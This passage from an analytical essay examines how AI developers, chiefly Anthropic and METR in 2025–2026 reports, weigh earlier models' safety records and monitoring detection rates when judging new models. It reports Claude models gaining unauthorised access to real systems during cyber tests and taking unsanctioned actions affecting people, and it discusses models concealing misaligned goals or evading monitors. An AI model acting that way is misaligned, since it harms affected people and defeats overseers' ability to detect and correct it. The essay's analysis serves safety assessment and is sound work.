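An analyst can also easily choose a convenient series. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models judge written requirements. The false alarm rate was 20% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for GPT-5.4, a change of 0.34 in log odds. It was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of 0.70. Sonnet and Opus are separate product lines, so an analyst could count that difference as a version change or leave it out, and the choice would change the estimate of s. A developer should decide which tests and models to include before looking at the results.

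Data from more versions would make the estimate much more precise. A developer needs about six changes between successive versions, which means seven models, to bring the 95% upper limit down to twice the estimate, with each model tested enough that chance has little effect on its results. At one release every ten to twelve weeks, that would take a little over a year. But none of these studies tested whether rare failures change about as much as common ones.

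## How AI risk reports have weighed earlier models, 2025 to 2026

AI developers already reason from old models to new ones, but only qualitatively. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the behavior of previous models as part of its evidence about each new one. By April 2026, the company was calling this its continuity argument and had begun to give it less weight.

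### Anthropic's continuity argument

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models in use in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The assessment also applied to later models if they were similar enough. Anthropic (2025) accepted Claude Opus 4.1 on this basis, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In effect, the discount weight was either 1 or 0, as under IEC 61508, but Anthropic had to judge how much similarity was enough.

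Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, puts experience with prior models first among its arguments, as does the company-wide Risk Report from the same month. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes the main claim, that Opus 4.6 was "sufficiently similar to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and its capabilities" to make dangerous goals very unlikely. The overall risk rating was again very low but not negligible.

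In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it believed that its earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide a dangerous goal across a huge number of conversations. If one of them had been pursuing such a goal, it would have expected to see warning signs, and it saw none after release. It concluded that its way of developing models tends to produce models without dangerous goals, at least when the new model is broadly like the old ones.

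Mythos Preview put that last condition in doubt. Its capability lead over Opus 4.6 was larger than earlier models' leads over their predecessors, so Anthropic gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument" than before, without saying how much less. Anthropic still counted the argument as some evidence because it thought the argument held for the aspects of development most relevant to alignment (how well a model's aims match its developer's). It redacted some of the supporting detail to protect its intellectual property, so outside readers can't judge how similar those aspects were. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

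A larger jump in capability is a sensible reason to assume a larger s, the typical change in the failure rate between versions. But nobody has published a way to convert a capability jump into a value of s, and AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its tests.

Anthropic used the argument again in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Claim 3.1 is that experience with prior models makes "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" unlikely. A model is misaligned in this sense if its developer would object to its reasoning or aims, and the misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very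 low" in February to "low".

Claim 3.1 is one of four arguments. The other three draw on experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models, the training of the covered models, and tests of the covered models' alignment. Anthropic grades each conclusion as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the four together as "very unlikely".

Four arguments provide less support together if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each check's misses happen because the model is good at hiding, and such a model fools both checks, they both miss it 11% of the time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine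 oversight without being noticed).

Anthropic also lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". This possibility is the most serious problem for a discount based on past changes, because a series of small changes is little help in estimating the size of a rare large one.

Jumps in capability are hard to measure, as Model 2 shows. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A developer who uses the capability jump to decide how much to discount evidence from earlier models would have to choose between these measures, and could easily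 choose the convenient one.

Faults can also carry over from model to model. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in the system cards of earlier models. Assessors who expect a new model to share its predecessors' good behaviour should also expect it to share these faults, unless the developer has specifically addressed them.

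### METR's assessments

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings more readily than with the reasoning behind them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was very low, relying partly on experience with previous models.

In March 2026, METR was more critical of using Opus 4.5 as evidence about Opus 4.6. It had private information from Anthropic about the changes in scale and training, as well as its own capability measurements. METR concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue and still agreed that a model trained by Anthropic's current methods was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals.

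METR also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are part of B's own record, so they need no discount for a change of version. A widely used model can complete 30,000 sessions in well under a day, so a few weeks of use can provide far more evidence about moderately rare failures than A's record would at any plausible weight. But this evidence arrives after the release decision, and it counts only if someone would notice the failures.

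Outside evaluators also use earlier models to estimate what a new one can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It relied partly on trends from previous models and judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends, with only a few tests of its own. Using trends this way resembles the regression approach to partial pooling. It works better for capabilities, which improve fairly steadily and are measured by developers on hundreds of benchmarks, than for behaviour that has hardly ever appeared.

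In METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, a clean record from earlier models can't justify the same confidence in more capable ones, since the earlier models may have caused no catastrophe only because they were unable to.

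METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and METR drew on it for its later judgements about Mythos 5 and 5.1. The naive forecast in OpenAI's deployment simulations explicitly uses an old record numerically, but OpenAI used the forecast as a baseline for its new method, not as grounds for a safety claim. OpenAI also applied the forecast to failures common enough to count, whereas the continuity argument concerns failures that nobody has seen.

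### Counting models instead of sessions

The continuity argument takes a record with no observed severe failures and discounts it in words rather than numbers, but it isn't always clear what the record consists of. If a model has a dangerous goal that it pursues everywhere, the goal is a property of the whole model, so the sample size for a conclusion about what Anthropic's training methods tend to produce is the number of past models, not the number of sessions.

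Littlewood and Strigini applied a rule to successful products that starts from no prior knowledge. Under this rule, ten good models in a row give a 92% chance that the next one is good, assuming that the developer would have noticed a bad one. If the training methods produce a proportion q of bad models and the developer notices only half of them, the probability of ten apparently good models is (1 − 0.5 × q)^10 instead of (1 − q)^10, and the chance that the next model is good falls to 83%. Anthropic has other reasons to expect good models and need not start from no knowledge, but much of its confidence then depends on those reasons rather than on the record of earlier models.

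Misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, which Anthropic's reports call context-dependent, is different because it has a failure rate per session, so the calculations for A and B apply to it directly. thezvi notes that Anthropic is less confident about this kind. A longer record helps here because rare circumstances take many sessions to turn up.

### Failures that nobody notices

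Both versions of the argument depend on Anthropic's tests detecting dangerous propensities. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's April conclusion that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, and says it rests on the claim that the company's assessment would probably have detected them. METR had doubts about the same claim for Opus 4.6. It was unsure whether that model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the tests had missed some less serious misbehaviour.

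Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the developer notices a failure when one occurs. If sessions fail with probability p, the developer records a failure with probability d × p, and the probability of a record with no failures is

(1 − d × p)^n ≈ e^(−d × n × p)

This equals the probability of d × n clean sessions with perfect detection. If monitoring detects only a tenth of failures, A's 1,000,000 clean sessions count as 100,000. The 95% upper bound on A's failure rate then rises from 3 in a million to 30 in a million, before any adjustment for the change to B.

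The record can't establish the detection rate, d, because a low failure rate and a low detection rate both produce a clean record. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. When Anthropic found and scanned those in August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had noticed that incident when Anthropic published its February report on Opus 4.6, or when METR reviewed the report in March.

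Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. With a flat prior, finding all four known incidents gives a 95% posterior probability that the search detects at least 55% of such incidents. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who designed the search already knew about all four, and because the four would not include an incident that no search could recognise.

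thezvi objects that Anthropic noticed the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, and doubts that it would notice worse behaviour. The later search answers part of this objection, but a search months later can't help a developer decide whether to release the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues found reasons to doubt the monitoring too. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

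A low detection rate is less worrying if a misaligned model would have to act many times to do serious harm, as Anthropic argues for several of its risk scenarios. With a detection rate of 10%, the chance of noticing at least one of 30 attempts is 96%. This argument holds if the misses are random, for example because the developer reviews a random tenth of all sessions. It fails if the monitor always catches one kind of failure and never another. In that case, A's million sessions count in full for the first kind and not at all for the second, so counting them as 100,000 sessions would be wrong for both.

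The most extreme blind spot would arise if a model misbehaved only when it could avoid notice. In its April update, Anthropic accepts that a clean record would not be enough to rule out a model that avoided notice for many months, but thinks such a model very unlikely among those no more capable than Opus 4.6. If a model could hide this well, more data would help only up to a point. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that A is misaligned, and thinks that one misaligned model in five could hide perfectly. Even an endless clean record would leave a 2.2% chance that A is misaligned, and only evidence about A's ability to hide could lower that figure further.

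### When failures and detection change together

A more capable successor may fail at a different rate and also be harder to catch. People give a more capable model harder jobs and less supervision, and it may also be better at concealing a failure or recognising a test. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when explicitly told to. METR thought extra training could bring out more of this ability, although Anthropic had told METR privately that problems with the experiment had probably inflated the score.

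The recorded failure rate can therefore fall while the actual rate rises. Suppose model A fails in 10 of every million sessions and its developer notices half of these failures. Model B fails in 30 of every million, but the developer notices only a tenth. The recorded rate falls 40%, from 5 in a million to 3, even though B fails three times as often as A.

A developer could also make the opposite error and discard an old record that is still relevant. Anthropic said in April that its monitoring and alignment tests had improved since Opus 4.6. If a developer's detection rate doubles between versions, the recorded failure rate doubles even if behaviour stays the same, which could make the old record look irrelevant.

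These effects also distort any estimate of s from past versions. Let s_d be the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm of the detection rate, and r the correlation between that change and the change in the log failure rate. The recorded rates then vary by

(recorded s)² = s² + s_d² + 2 × r × s × s_d

If s and s_d are both 1 and r is −0.8, meaning that failures in worse models tend to be harder to detect, the recorded s is only 0.63. The square of s limits how much an old record can be worth, so the developer would set that limit 2.5 times too high. If the two changes were unrelated, the recorded s would be 1.4 and the developer would be too cautious. Nobody knows the sign of r for real models, so the developer has to measure the detection rate again for each version, using the same kinds of failure, before comparing the versions' records.

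### What a developer would have to publish

Readers can't test a phrase such as "less overall weight" because they can't tell what it rules out. In March, METR similarly complained that Anthropic never said how often misaligned behaviour could occur before it would count as evidence of dangerous goals. To make the reduced weight checkable, a developer would have to publish exposure counts, detection rates, the change it assumes between versions and the threshold at which its claim fails.

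An exposure count is the number of sessions in which the failure could have happened. A model has no chance to break into a server during a conversation about recipes, so millions of such conversations are no evidence about break-ins. Mythos 5 had that chance in AISI's test, because AISI had switched on internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Nine failures in 43 runs under those conditions are compatible with no recorded failures in millions of ordinary conversations. If only a tenth of A's million sessions involved tools and real systems, the exposure count for this kind of failure would be 100,000, even if every failure were detected. The developer should also report when the sessions took place and which safeguards were active.

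To measure detection, the developer can plant known failures among ordinary transcripts and count how many its monitoring finds. This test has to cover the whole system. The April update originally implied that Anthropic had attacked its entire system for monitoring training, but a correction three days later clarified that it had tested one key component. The overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If monitoring covers half of all sessions, flags 60% of the failures in them, and reviewers recognise 80% of those flagged, the overall rate is 24%.

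The assumed change can be a value for s or a limit R on how many times worse B could be than A. With imperfect detection, the earlier bound for a limited change becomes

upper bound for B = 3/(dA × 1,000,000/R + dB × 3,000)

where dA and dB are the detection rates for the two records. The table takes dB as 1, on the assumption that people examine every session in a short test, and shows what the developer needs in order to claim that B fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions.

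| Detection rate for A | A's million sessions count as | Discount weight needed for the change to B | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 37 times worse |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.054 | 19 times worse |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.27 | 3.7 times worse |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.54 | 1.9 times worse |
| 1% | 10,000 | Not possible | Claim fails even if B is no worse |

At a detection rate of 10%, the claim only just holds after a change as large as the 3.3-fold rise in hateful content between two OpenAI models. If B's test also caught only a tenth of failures, the tipping point would be 3.4 times worse, leaving almost no margin.

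The developer also needs to plant enough failures to measure d precisely. If monitoring finds 10 of 100, the estimate is 10%, but the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 6%, which would reduce the tipping point to roughly twofold. If monitoring finds 100 of 1,000, the lower limit is about 8.5% and the tipping point is about threefold. Planting a thousand failures takes little effort compared with running 27,000 more sessions of B, but the results are useful only if the planted failures resemble real ones.

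Others could then test the discount against experience. If a developer assumed before each release that the failure rate would at most triple, others could count how often it more than tripled, at least for failures common enough to measure. Confidence in improvement (φ) could be tested the same way.

A developer has some reason to withhold detailed detection rates, since they might help people evade its monitoring. It could still give the full figures to an outside reviewer and publish the tipping point. METR has already worked this way. For its March review, it read the passages Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.
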